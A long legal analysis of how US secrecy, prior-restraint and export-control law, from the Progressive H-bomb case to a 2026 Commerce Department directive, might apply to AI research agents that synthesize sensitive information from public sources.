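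Hand's reasoning depends on the government's lack of interest in secrecy. No authority had ordered, or even suggested, that the manufacturers withhold anything. He did not have to decide how the law would apply if Heine had used open sources to work out a figure that the Army was hiding. In such a case, the defence could point out that every source was lawful, and the prosecutor could answer, in Hand's own terms, that the government had guarded the substance of the conclusion.

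### The test for prior restraint

Heine's case was about punishment. American courts are much more reluctant to allow prior restraints, which are government orders that stop something from being published.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), usually called the Pentagon Papers case. The government wanted to stop The New York Times and The Washington Post from publishing a leaked, classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. The Court ruled against the government, six to three. In an unsigned opinion, it said there is a "heavy presumption" against any prior restraint and that the government had not met its "heavy burden" of justifying one. The Court did not define that burden, so the test has to be inferred from the separate opinions of the six Justices in the majority.

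| Justice | When a court may stop publication |
|---|---|
| Black and Douglas | Never, where the press is publishing news |
| Brennan | When the government proves that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something like the endangering of a troopship at sea |
| Stewart, joined by White | When disclosure will "surely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation or its people |
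| White, joined by Stewart | Perhaps on a lesser showing, if Congress has expressly authorised such orders within suitable limits |
| Marshall | Not where Congress has declined to forbid the publication |

White also warned that the newspapers could still face prosecution after they published. He was confident that publishing the documents would do "substantial damage to public interests", and said he would have no difficulty upholding convictions on facts too weak to justify an injunction.

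### How Morland gathered his material

Morland was a freelance writer with a degree in economics and a few undergraduate science courses. In 1978 The Progressive's editor, Erwin Knoll, and managing editor, Samuel Day, commissioned him to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. They hoped that less mystery would lead to more public debate and improve the chances of disarmament.

Morland worked on the article for about six months. He had no security clearance and had never seen classified weapons documents. He read public sources, visited weapons plants with the Energy Department's permission and interviewed employees, usually telling them who he was and what he was doing. The Christian Science Monitor described his method as diligent research combined with "cagey interviewing of unsuspecting scientists". The article therefore drew on more than published documents, and some of the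 scientists may have told him more than they should have.

Day sent drafts to outside reviewers. One draft reached George Rathjens, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had for years challenged his graduate students to produce a workable hydrogen bomb design. None had succeeded. He urged the magazine not to publish and, when the editors refused, sent the draft to the Energy Department.

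According to *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), Day sent the department a copy of the article on 27 February 1979 and asked it in a letter to verify the technical accuracy. Officials replied within days that a significant portion was Secret Restricted Data, the statutory category of nuclear secrets, and offered to help rewrite those passages so that the rest could appear. The editors declined, and the government sued on 8 March. Robert Warren, a federal judge from Milwaukee, took over the case after the judge in Madison withdrew because he was a friend of the magazine. Warren issued a temporary restraining order on 9 March.

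### The arguments over Morland's article

The government relied on the born secret doctrine. While the case was pending, Goodale pointed out in *'Born Classified'* (1979) that the government therefore had to show only that the article contained Restricted Data and that the publisher had the state of mind the Act required.

The government also claimed a power to censor public-domain information that became dangerous when "drawn together, synthesized and collated". It argued that the danger lay in concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". This is the mosaic argument applied to a private author. But the government also made the more ordinary claim that the article contained a core of information nobody had ever published, and if that was true, it could win without the mosaic argument.

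The magazine replied that any diligent reader could find the information and that other countries already had it or could get it. Its lawyers relied on *Heine*. They also argued that the country was not at war and that the government's predictions of harm were conjecture.

Expert witnesses disagreed. Theodore Postol, who worked at Argonne National Laboratory, said a competent physicist could derive the article's content from an encyclopedia entry. The physicist Hans Bethe, testifying for the government, said the public literature did not reveal the design. Postol's public sources included an article by Bethe.

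No one cross-examined either man, because Warren decided the matter on written statements and legal argument. The most important statements were classified. The magazine's lawyers obtained clearances to read them, but Morland and the editors refused clearances because the conditions would have limited what they could publish. They therefore could not see part of the case against them.

### Why Warren stopped publication

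Warren found that the article contained concepts that were vital to the hydrogen bomb and not available to the public. He wrote that public sources suggested several possible designs, but that none correctly described the type the United States used.

Warren also gave weight to the skill that synthesis required. Morland had needed enough expertise to recognise what was relevant and to ask the right questions or guess correctly. Warren compared him to the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the yield of the first nuclear explosion from photographs in Life magazine. In Warren's view, information that someone like Taylor could derive might still not be obvious to people with less skill or motivation.

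Hand had treated the effort of finding and arranging facts as legally irrelevant, but Warren used it as evidence that the result was not really public. Warren's approach becomes harder to defend as research agents improve, because users need less skill to find and arrange the facts.

Warren conceded that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and many scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a hydrogen bomb sooner, at a time when only five countries had one.

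He then described a "disparity of risk" between the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe freedom of the press, but that error could be corrected later, whereas wrongly allowing it might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

Warren did not put the argument in numbers, but it has a simple form. Let *p* be the probability that publication leads to catastrophe, *C* the cost of the catastrophe, and *F* the cost of suppressing an article that would have been harmless. Stopping publication has the lower expected cost if

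*pC* > (1 − *p*)*F*

If the catastrophe would be a million times worse than the wrongful suppression, a probability of about one in a million is enough to justify an injunction. That is far below Stewart's requirement that damage will "surely" follow. Warren stated in his findings that publication "will result in" direct, immediate and irreparable damage by helping other countries build the weapon faster. But his legal conclusions refer only to a "likelihood" of such injury, and elsewhere he wrote that the article "could possibly" help a medium-sized country. The argument from disparity of risk would justify suppressing almost anything that might slightly help someone build a hydrogen bomb. The best defence of Warren's decision is that the injunction was temporary and a later court could lift it, whereas nobody could have withdrawn the article once other governments had read it.

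Warren gave three reasons why the Pentagon Papers decision did not require him to side with the magazine:

- **Age.** The Vietnam study described events from three to twenty years earlier. The hydrogen bomb was a current weapon, although its basic design was older than most of those events.
- **Harm.** Warren wrote that the government had shown little more than possible embarrassment in 1971. That is not a fair summary of the majority, since White expected substantial damage and Stewart agreed with the government about some of the documents.
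- **Statute.** The Atomic Energy Act forbids people from disclosing Restricted Data if they have reason to believe it will injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and it allows the government to seek an injunction. No such law had applied to the Vietnam study.

The last point is the strongest, because it answers the objection White and Marshall had raised. But an authorising statute still has to be constitutional, and Stewart had written that courts would have to decide that too. Warren held that the Act was neither vague nor too broad as applied to the magazine. He added that he would have granted the injunction even without the Act.

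Warren was reluctant to rule, so he offered the parties a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer to try to negotiate the deletions. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group founded by atomic scientists, had suggested the panel. The editors refused to bargain over their constitutional rights, the New Zealand newspaper Press reported in *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979). Warren told the court he had hoped to avoid what might become "a dangerous precedent", and on 26 March he issued the injunction, which covered only the Restricted Data in the article.

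### Secrets on a library shelf

Soon afterwards, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found two government reports on weapons development on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library. Officials had declassified the reports by mistake, and they had been there for several years. Both sides agreed that one report revealed the three concepts that the government called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb. The defence also produced newspaper, magazine and encyclopedia articles that discussed some of the concepts, and asked Warren to lift the injunction.

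On 15 June Warren refused, relying on an earlier appeals court ruling that classified information enters the public domain only through official disclosure. He held that the library reports did not qualify because their release had been an error, and officials had removed them as soon as they discovered it. He could not tell whether any foreign scientist or spy had read them. He held that the press articles did not qualify either, because they were vague and speculative, and only Morland's article gave an accurate, detailed account of all three concepts together.

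This approach leaves very little in the public domain. It excludes a journalist's correct guess, because readers cannot rely on it, and a correct government report that officials released by mistake. A court taking this approach might treat an agent's conclusion as undisclosed even if the agent drew it from a hundred public pages, several of which already stated it as a possibility.

Warren had a point about reliability, since picking the right design out of many published guesses would save a weapons programme a good deal of work. But readers would also need to know that the choice was right, and Warren helped them by calling Morland's account "accurate" in his published opinion. In April, a group of Argonne scientists had complained to a senator that the government was already confirming in its court papers that Morland was broadly correct.

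### Why no appeals court ruled

The magazine appealed to the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago. The government added the argument that the First Amendment does not protect technical data at all.

Meanwhile Chuck Hansen, a Californian programmer who researched nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote to another senator about what he had deduced from public sources. His letter included a hydrogen bomb design that he had worked out without seeing Morland's article. The Energy Department declared the letter classified and got an order to stop a student newspaper in Berkeley from printing it, but the Madison Press Connection, a Wisconsin newspaper, published it on 16 September.

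Hansen's design was less accurate than Morland's, but his letter was some evidence for the magazine's claim that a determined outsider could find the information. By then, however, the lawsuit had made more clues public.

After the letter appeared in print, the government told the court that its case no longer served a purpose. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) contains only the case details and the word "DISMISSED", dated 1 October. The magazine published Morland's article in its November issue, and a month later he printed corrections based partly on what he had learned during the lawsuit. In 1980 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone over the affair.

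Morland and the magazine got to publish, but only after the injunction had delayed them for about six months. The Christian Science Monitor wrote that they "won", though no appeals court ever held that the injunction was wrong.

### How much weight does the injunction carry?

A preliminary injunction keeps things as they are until a trial. To get one, the government had to show that it was reasonably likely to win, along with irreparable harm and a favourable balance of interests. It did not have to prove its case, and there was no trial.

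A ruling by one federal district judge also does not bind other judges, even in the same district, though they may follow it if they find the reasoning persuasive. Parker (2009) writes in an encyclopedia entry, *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, that Warren's opinion "continues to provide precedent" for later decisions on classification. That is true only in the sense that other judges may choose to follow it. *Heine*, decided by an appeals court after a full trial, binds federal trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. *Gorin* and the Pentagon Papers case bind every American court.

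The government seems to have been reluctant to go to court again to block a publication. In 2015 Kenneth Ford, a physicist who had worked on the hydrogen bomb, published a history of the programme. The Energy Department asked for extensive changes but did not try to stop the book, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections* (2015). Ford had tried to leave out anything still secret, so officials may have had less to fear from him than from Morland.

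### What separated the cases

| | *Gorin* | *Heine* | Pentagon Papers | *Progressive* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Naval counter-espionage | Aircraft production | Vietnam policy | Hydrogen bomb design |
| Statute | Espionage Act | Espionage Act | None authorising an injunction | Atomic Energy Act |
| Had the government guarded the information? | Yes | No | Yes, until the leak | Yes, apart from the library error |
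| Timing | After disclosure | After disclosure | Before most of the study appeared | Before publication |
| Result | Convictions upheld | Espionage conviction reversed | Injunction refused | Temporary injunction granted |

The subject and the statute explain these results better than timing does. Courts normally demand more from the government to stop publication than to punish it, yet the government lost when it prosecuted Heine after the fact and won when it tried to stop The Progressive in advance. In the latter case, Warren thought a mistake could cost millions of lives, and Congress had passed a law specifically about nuclear weapons information. The government had also tried to protect the bomb's design for decades, whereas it had let aircraft manufacturers talk to anyone.

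### Which reasoning would apply to an agent's report?

Outside nuclear subjects, *Heine* is the closest precedent for most agents' work. Suppose an agent uses company websites and local newspapers to compile a table of the workforce and capacity of every shipyard in the country. If the Navy has never tried to keep those figures secret, Hand's reasoning protects the table, however much better organised it is than its sources.

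The law is less certain if the agent works out something the Navy is hiding, such as the date a particular submarine will leave the yard. That date is "guarded information" in *Gorin*'s sense even if the clues to it are unguarded. A prosecutor would still have to prove bad faith. None of these courts decided whether a guarded fact loses its protection when an outsider can deduce it from unguarded ones.

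To stop the user from publishing the date, the government would have to meet the Pentagon Papers test, assuming the court treated the report as the user's speech. The Supreme Court has accepted the date of a troopship's departure in wartime as one of the few possible grounds for prior restraint. Blocking publication of a peacetime maintenance schedule would be much harder to justify.

In a nuclear weapons case, the government would start with the Atomic Energy Act and cite *Progressive*. Zhang and Henderson see "a high chance" that a court would treat a model's synthesis of public nuclear information as an unlawful communication of Restricted Data. The Act's wording supports their view, but Warren's decision supports it less than they suggest. He found that Morland had disclosed concepts absent from the public literature, so the injunction did not depend on the mosaic argument alone. Morland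 had also interviewed people inside the weapons programme, which an agent reading public pages would not have done.

Zhang and Henderson also argue that Warren more or less assumed the publisher had "reason to believe" the information would cause harm once the government had shown that it could. His findings provide another basis for that conclusion, since officials had told the editors directly on 1 and 2 March that it would. A person whose agent has just finished a report has had no such warning, although someone who asked for the internal design of a warhead would find it hard to claim the result was a surprise.

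The government could seek an injunction in 1979 because Rathjens and Day had both sent it the article before publication. White had observed eight years earlier that publication usually happens before officials can object. A user can post an agent's report online within a minute of its completion, and the government would then have to decide whether to prosecute.

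## Who would be liable for an AI agent's reconstruction?

Suppose a student asks a research agent why nuclear weapons became smaller during the Cold War. The agent reads several hundred public pages and returns a report in which one paragraph describes the inside of a warhead closely enough to fit the definition of Restricted Data. The student, the model's developer and the operators of the search engine and other tools all had a part in producing that paragraph. If the model has open weights, meaning that anyone can download the numbers it learned in training, whoever published them also had a part.

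Probably nobody has committed a crime when the agent's report first appears. The Atomic Energy Act punishes people who acquire or pass on Restricted Data with a particular state of mind, which a curious student using the agent and an unaware company running it lack. The risk of liability grows once somebody recognises that the report contains Restricted Data and passes it on, or keeps running a system that produces it.

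### The offences in the Atomic Energy Act

The main offence is in section 2274 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code, *Communication of Restricted Data*, which applies to anyone who has such data, "lawfully or unlawfully", and communicates it to "any individual or person". Another section, *Receipt of Restricted Data*, makes acquiring the data a separate offence, and a third covers insiders.

| Offence | Who can commit it | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
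|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating, § 2274(a) | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life in prison and $100,000 |
| Communicating, § 2274(b) | Anyone | Reason to believe that someone will use the data for either purpose | Ten years and $50,000 |
| Acquiring, § 2275 | Anyone | The same intent as in § 2274(a) | Life in prison and $100,000 |
| Disclosing to an unauthorised person, § 2277 | Current and former federal employees, soldiers, contractors and licensees | Knowing, or having reason to believe, that the data is Restricted and the recipient unauthorised | $12,500 |

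"Reason to believe" is easier to prove than intent, because it depends on what the person had grounds to expect. But the text requires reason to believe that someone *will* use the data this way, so a mere possibility is not enough. Receiving the data is a crime only with intent, although Zhang and Henderson write as if the lower standard also applied to recipients.

Attempting to communicate or acquire the data is also a crime, so someone who asks an agent for a warhead design on behalf of a foreign government could be guilty even if the design is wrong.

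Under the U.S. Code, the FBI investigates suspected violations and only the Attorney General can bring a case. Prosecutors have ten years to charge anyone with the first three offences in the table, so a saved conversation with an agent could be useful evidence for years.

### The user

The student asked out of curiosity, so receiving the paragraph was no crime, and merely keeping it is probably lawful too.

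Passing the paragraph on is riskier. If the student emails it to a classmate, a prosecutor would struggle to show that the student had reason to expect harm. That would be easier to show if the student posted it publicly, where foreign governments can read it. Even pasting the paragraph into another company's chatbot to check it could count as communicating it, because a "person" can be a corporation under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*. This would still be a crime only if the student had the required state of mind.

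Section 2274 does not expressly require people to know that what they share is Restricted Data, but a student who takes the paragraph for textbook physics has little reason to think that anyone will use it to injure the country. Insiders have less protection, because a defence contractor's employee who recognises the paragraph as Restricted Data and knowingly gives it to an unauthorised friend commits an offence even with no reason to expect harm.

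### Who communicates when an agent answers?

The student received the paragraph from a computer, but a prosecutor would have to identify someone who communicated it. The closest recent ruling concerns the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser with an assistant that can shop for its users. Amazon won an injunction to keep the assistant off its site, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the injunction on 4 August 2026.

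McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's reasoning that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On that reasoning, the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. By analogy, the student used a tool to write a report for personal use, and nobody communicated anything to anyone.

A developer would surely raise this defence, but it has weaknesses. The judges limited their holding to "access" under the hacking law and wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Perplexity's users reached Amazon through their own computers, whereas many research agents run on the developer's servers, so the text goes from the company to the user. The ruling may not last, since Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case on 18 August, according to FindLaw.

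The Atomic Energy Act also defines "person" more broadly than the hacking law does, including any "other entity" and any "agent" of the people and organisations it lists. Congress wrote this definition in 1954, presumably with human representatives in mind. Extending it to software would achieve little, because a court cannot imprison a program and would still have to decide which human or company was responsible.

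On the technology blog Techdirt, Mike Masnick compares Perplexity's case with that of Robert Morris, who released a self-spreading program onto the early internet in 1988. A court convicted Morris under the hacking law for what the program did, since he was the only person involved. In the student's case, either the student or the developer could be liable. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, comments beneath McCarthy's article that a provider may become the responsible party if it helps its users enough, but that the line is "undefined and currently invisible". A developer whose system chose the searches, picked the sources and wrote the paragraph has given its user far more help than the maker of a word processor does.

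Defamation law may help to draw that line, because it also depends on someone having communicated a statement. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July Google failed to end a lawsuit over false statements by its AI. The decision does not make Google liable, but a final ruling that Google had published those statements would strengthen the argument that developers communicate what their models write.

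### The developer

Zhang and Henderson think a developer could be liable even for a synthesis of public sources, and they cite the industry's own warnings as evidence of reason to believe in harm. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote that it had warned a year earlier that advanced models might pose "real risks" within two to three years, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. It now thought those risks were substantially closer. Zhang and Henderson argue that Judge Warren inferred reason to believe from the danger of the information itself, and that a court could do so more easily when a company has publicly predicted that danger.

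Such warnings are weaker evidence than they seem. The offence concerns the specific data communicated and what will happen to it, so a forecast that models might become dangerous does not show that the company expected a particular paragraph to reach someone who would misuse it. OpenAI makes a similar argument in a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If courts treated general warnings as evidence of guilt, companies would have a good reason to stop publishing them.

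It would be much more damaging if the developer's experts had found before release that the model produced accurate warhead details. If the company released it anyway, it could hardly claim that it hadn't expected such output.

The number of users matters too. Suppose one recipient in a million would use the paragraph to harm the United States. Any single answer is then almost certainly harmless. But if the agent gives the paragraph to a million people who act independently, the chance that at least one of them misuses it is

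1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

The Act does not specify whether a court should consider each answer separately or all of them together. A developer would prefer that the court consider them separately, and the phrase "any individual or person" fits that reading slightly better.

The developer could also argue that it falls outside the Act, which applies to people who have possession of, access to or control over the data. Before the student's question, the company had only a system capable of producing the data. A prosecutor could reply that the company's servers briefly held the finished text before sending it. Another defence is that the Secretary of Energy had made no written decision about the paragraph, although this is less persuasive if the paragraph matches an existing government secret.

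Zhang and Henderson's main precedent is also weak support for a conviction, because Warren's injunction was a civil order and prosecutors have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. Courts also tend to interpret ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour, under the rule of lenity. The Ninth Circuit relied on this rule in Perplexity's case, partly because Amazon's theory could have exposed ordinary users to criminal charges.

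A developer that sells its models to a federal agency is a government contractor, so the insider offence could also apply to it. That offence does not require the contractor to expect harm, but the contractor must communicate the data "knowingly", and nobody at the company read the paragraph before the student did. The company would lose much of this protection if it learned what the paragraph was and left the agent running unchanged.

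### The operators of the tools

The search company supplied public pages, and a service that runs code may have supplied a calculation. Neither had to see the finished paragraph or know its purpose. If one of the pages contained a leaked weapon design, the search company transmitted Restricted Data, but it had no particular reason to expect harm unless someone had alerted it. A conspiracy charge would require an agreement, and answering an automated request for a web page is unlikely to count as one.

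These companies are therefore the least likely to be liable, unless they also run the agent. A company that provides the search engine, the model and the servers would have to defend itself as a developer.

### Publishers of open weights

A model's weights might also be secret. Zhang and Henderson suggest that open weights could be "born secret" if people can retrieve nuclear weapons information from them. They think perhaps only the outputs would be secret if a developer keeps the weights private and can filter those outputs.

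The first part of this is plausible for a model that has memorised a secret document. The weights would then contain a scrambled copy, and the Act covers any "information involving or incorporating Restricted Data". It also lists a "model" among the things that can contain such data, although Congress presumably meant physical models in 1954.

The argument is much weaker for the student's agent, which worked the paragraph out from web pages. Its weights may hold only general physics and the ability to reason about what it reads. If being able to derive a secret were enough to make something Restricted Data, a talented physicist's education would be Restricted Data too. Zhang and Henderson partly recognise the difference, since they recommend that the government evaluate open models that contain nuclear information separately from systems that could use tools to reconstruct secrets.

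Their distinction based on filters is also hard to find in the Act. A warhead drawing is Restricted Data even in a locked safe, so an output filter should not change the status of information stored in private weights, though it does affect whether anyone communicates that information. A publisher of open weights releases everything in them at once. Users can remove any filter, and the publisher can never recall the copies. A publisher that knew the model had memorised a weapon design would probably be in the worst legal position of any party in this example.

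### Stopping a release in advance

The government can act before a crime occurs. Under the U.S. Code, the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction when officials judge that a person "has engaged or is about to engage" in violating the Act or its regulations. If officials show the court that this is so, the judge can issue a temporary or permanent order. The government used this power against The Progressive.

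An injunction would be most useful against a developer that had announced a date for releasing its weights, and would probably come too late against the student. An order requiring a developer to block certain answers would have to describe them, and an exact description might itself reveal the secret.

Zhang and Henderson write that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could also subpoena a developer to examine its model's outputs. This would be a less drastic first step and could show whether there was anything worth taking to court.

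### Is an agent's answer protected speech?

If an agent's report is speech under the First Amendment, the government has to meet the Pentagon Papers test to stop its publication. Otherwise, the government can stop it much more easily.

The best-known ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by a mother who alleges that a chatbot caused her 14-year-old son to kill himself. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, refused to dismiss the case on free speech grounds. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech "at this stage", according to Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*. She also let the company rely on its users' right to receive that output. The title of the law firm Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) therefore overstates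 the decision.

The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* reported in July 2026 that courts had still given no definitive guidance. The column also cites a 2021 article by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who argued that a language model produces text without intent to communicate. Some lawyers oppose protection for other reasons.

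Several free speech advocates think Conway was wrong. FIRE, a civil liberties group, argued in a brief that she broke with an established First Amendment tradition. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) argues that AI output is speech, not conduct, and that treating it as conduct would let the government decide what AI may tell people.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, offer a more useful approach for the student's report. They doubt that courts will give a model its own rights, but expect them to protect its text as the speech of the person using it. The reader's right to receive information also supports protecting the text. On this view, a student who publishes the report is speaking, just as Morland was when he used a typewriter. A court could still stop the student from publishing, as Warren stopped Morland's article even though he accepted that it was speech.

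Mark and Scher expect less protection for weights, which they compare to object code, the machine-readable version of a program. The Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code in a 1999 case about encryption software. Training algorithms probably count as expression because engineers discuss them with one another, but nobody exchanges ideas by reading billions of weights. The Supreme Court has not ruled on either question. If Mark and Scher are right, the government could block the release of a model more easily than the publication of a report the model wrote.

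Mark and Scher also consider whether the government could classify research into how AI systems are built, using the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent. They conclude that Congress would first have to authorise it explicitly, and that blocking publication would be a prior restraint. In 1979 the government could cite the proven destructive power of nuclear weapons, but they saw no comparable demonstration for AI. The government may therefore find it easier to suppress the student's warhead paragraph than a paper on how to build the agent that wrote it.

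### Could a state impose its own rules?

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for certain mass casualties involving their models, including ones caused by nuclear weapons. The governor vetoed it. Zhang and Henderson argue that federal law might have displaced the bill's nuclear provisions anyway. Under the doctrine of field preemption, federal regulation of a subject can be so extensive that it leaves no room for state law. They note that the Atomic Energy Act has no savings clause, which would preserve other laws.

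The Act does contain a similar provision, under which its secrecy offences "shall not exclude the applicable provisions of any other laws" (U.S. Code). A court might read this as covering only other federal laws, but the text has no such limit. SB 1047 also addressed a different problem, since it concerned deaths, while the Act's offences concern the communication of data, whether or not anyone dies. A developer could have obeyed both. Field preemption remains a real risk for a state law that defined nuclear secrets itself, but the Act gives no reason to displace state rules on chemical or biological weapons.

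Congress could settle who is liable by passing a new law. President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 calling for a single national AI standard, and in June 2026 two members of Congress, one from each party, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. In a commentary, the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) concludes that displacing state AI laws will still require a bipartisan compromise.

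### Why prosecutors might hold back

Prosecutions over leaked Restricted Data are rare, according to Mark and Scher. One reason is that a trial can reveal more than the leak did. To convict the student, the government would have to prove that the paragraph was Restricted Data, which could confirm the agent's answer as the 1979 court papers confirmed Morland's.

Prosecutors can also use other laws. In 2008 they charged Ben-Ami Kadish with espionage. Kadish, an American, was accused of passing about 150 documents to an Israeli contact. Some of the documents contained Restricted Data, and Mark and Scher think his conduct plainly violated the Atomic Energy Act. The Espionage Act would be a less obvious choice against the student, who took nothing from a government file.

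Zhang and Henderson cite no prosecution or subpoena of an AI company under the Atomic Energy Act. They urge the government to publish clear thresholds for when a model raises questions about nuclear secrets, and to tell developers how to test for them. A few large companies may be able to settle such questions privately with officials, but a small developer about to publish a model's weights may not know whom to ask.

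## Can a synthesis be restricted without being classified?

US export law restricts some unclassified technical information, even for private individuals who have never worked for the government. For example, an engineer in Ohio may need a licence to explain a manufacturing process to a colleague in the same office if the colleague is a foreign national. The law can therefore restrict how a user shares an agent's report even if the report is unclassified.

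In June 2026 the Commerce Department used this law to cut off access to two of Anthropic's models. This was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

### Technology, release and deemed exports

The broadest of these rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. They cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information necessary to develop, produce or use a covered item.

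That definition leaves out much of what governments keep secret. A submarine's sailing date and Sean Gorman's map of fibre-optic cables are not technology, because they don't help anyone make or operate anything. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, information outside the definition is not subject to the EAR. But an agent that works out how to make a heat-resistant coating for jet engine blades has produced technology.

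Releasing technology to a foreign person inside the United States is called a deemed export, because the law treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, a person releases technology by letting a foreign person inspect something that reveals it, or by exchanging it with them in speech or writing. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that American citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

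If an American user in Ohio reads the agent's paragraph on coatings, nothing has been exported. Emailing it to a supplier in Brazil is an export, and showing it to a French colleague on a work visa is a deemed export to France. Either may be lawful without a licence, depending on the technology, the country, the recipient and the intended use.

The State Department controls "technical data" about military items in much the same way, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Berkeley Lab, a government research laboratory in California, warns its staff that under the ITAR, just letting a foreign national see controlled technology counts as an export.

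### Is a synthesis of published sources published?

The Commerce Department's EAR do not apply to unclassified technology that somebody has made available to the public without restricting its further distribution, such as in a library book or on a public website. This exclusion was still in force in August 2026, according to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*. It has a few exceptions. For example, computer files that a machine can use directly to make a gun frame remain subject to the EAR even after someone posts them online. The ITAR have a similar exclusion for information in the public domain.

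A research agent's sources are usually published in this sense, but its report may not be. The closest official guidance is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 734* (2011), a set of questions and answers that the bureau has since replaced. One answer concerned companies that charge high prices for "retrieving and organizing information in a useful way". If the same information was in a public library, it stayed outside the EAR regardless of the price. By that reasoning, an agent's table of published measurements can be exported as freely as the papers it came from.

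The same guidance was stricter about expertise. A professor who advised a foreign company on making tiny electronic devices would "quite possibly" need a licence, because applying knowledge abroad counted as exporting it. The guidance did not treat such advice as published, even though much of what a professor knows comes from published work.

Another answer concerned consultants who sold handbooks on building chip factories. A handbook cost about $500 to publish and sold for about $15,000, and the bureau considered it subject to the EAR because the price was so far above the cost. The present definition of "published" has no price test. If anyone who wanted a copy could buy one, the consultants could now argue that the handbook was published.

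None of these examples involved a conclusion that was missing from every source. Such a conclusion is probably not "published" under the wording of the rule, because nobody has yet made it available to the public. The exclusion covers technology that the public can obtain and does not mention technology that the public could work out, so it probably wouldn't help the user to argue that any competent reader of the same papers could have reached the conclusion.

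The user can solve this problem by publishing the conclusion. The questions and answers accompanying the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) confirm that the EAR do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". Posting the paragraph publicly would therefore not require a licence, even though sending it only to an engineer in Brazil might.

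Members of the public noticed this before the bureau adopted the current definition. One called internet posting a "loophole", and another warned of intentional abuse. The bureau answered in the final rule, also titled *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), that published technology is nonetheless outside the EAR. In 2015, the State Department had considered a tighter rule for military data that would have required people to get government approval before putting such data in the public domain. The bureau received thirty comments opposing that provision, even though it was the State Department's, and the State Department did not adopt it with the 2016 changes.

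A related exclusion covers fundamental research, which means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share. A student who plans to publish an agent's findings on coatings could discuss them with a foreign colleague beforehand. But if the student cuts a paragraph from the paper because it seems too dangerous, that paragraph becomes subject to the EAR, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The student would then have to consider whether sharing it requires a licence, which would not be necessary if they published everything.

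Publishing the paragraph solves only the export problem, because the Atomic Energy Act still applies if the paragraph contains Restricted Data. The EAR also control certain activities by Americans anywhere in the world that are connected with missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An American who knowingly used an agent to help a foreign missile programme could not rely on the defence that all the sources were public.

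### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in a letter to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern.

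The letter was an "is informed" letter, in which the department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

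The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One was a power to set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other was a rule about the risk of an item being diverted to military intelligence services in particular countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about those services, but it found no precedent for applying that rule to every foreign person regardless of country.

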